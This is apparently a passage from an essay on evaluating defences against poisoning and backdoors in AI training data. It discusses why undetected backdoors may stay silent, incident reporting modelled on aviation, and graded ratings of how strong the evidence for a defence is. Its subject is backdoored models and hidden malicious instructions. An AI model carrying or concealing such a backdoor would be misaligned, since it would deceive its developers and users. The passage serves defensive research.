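If ten attacks have succeeded and d is 5%, silence is the most likely outcome, with a probability of about 60%. If d is 50%, that probability falls to about 0.1%, and silence would be strong evidence against ten successful attacks. Nobody knows the value of d. It was presumably high for Tay, which misbehaved in public, and is probably much lower for a backdoor that only its maker knows how to activate.

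Many of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' study compared incident reporting for AI with the successful systems in aviation. The comparison is less encouraging for poisoning, because a poisoning attack is easier to miss than a plane crash and incident reports can only cover attacks that someone has noticed. The reports would be more informative if developers also looked for backdoors regularly and published how often they found none.

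None of this implies that undiscovered poison is common. Attackers may prefer easier methods, such as hiding malicious instructions in a web page that an AI system will read. Poisoning incidents would then be rare even if every defence were useless, so their rarity would not be evidence that the defences work.

### Why rate the evidence at all

Developers are releasing models while the tests still have these weaknesses, and someone has to decide what to do about the training data. That is a reason for experts to rate defences now, though one could argue that they should wait for better tests. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm.

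A graded rating makes it easier to act while acknowledging uncertainty. GRADE separates confidence in the evidence from the strength of a recommendation, so a precaution with few drawbacks may be worth taking even if the evidence for it is poor. For example, recording where each training file came from does not lower a model's accuracy and may help investigators later. A defence that lowers accuracy by five points should need better evidence.

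Stating the reasons for a rating also lets other people challenge it. If a reviewer writes only that a defence is "promising", a critic has little to argue with. If the reviewer writes "low, because the inventors chose all the attacks", an outsider knows which experiment could change the rating, and the inventors can object if the reason is wrong. The reviewer should also date the rating and list the tests considered, so that later readers can tell whether it came before or after an important result.
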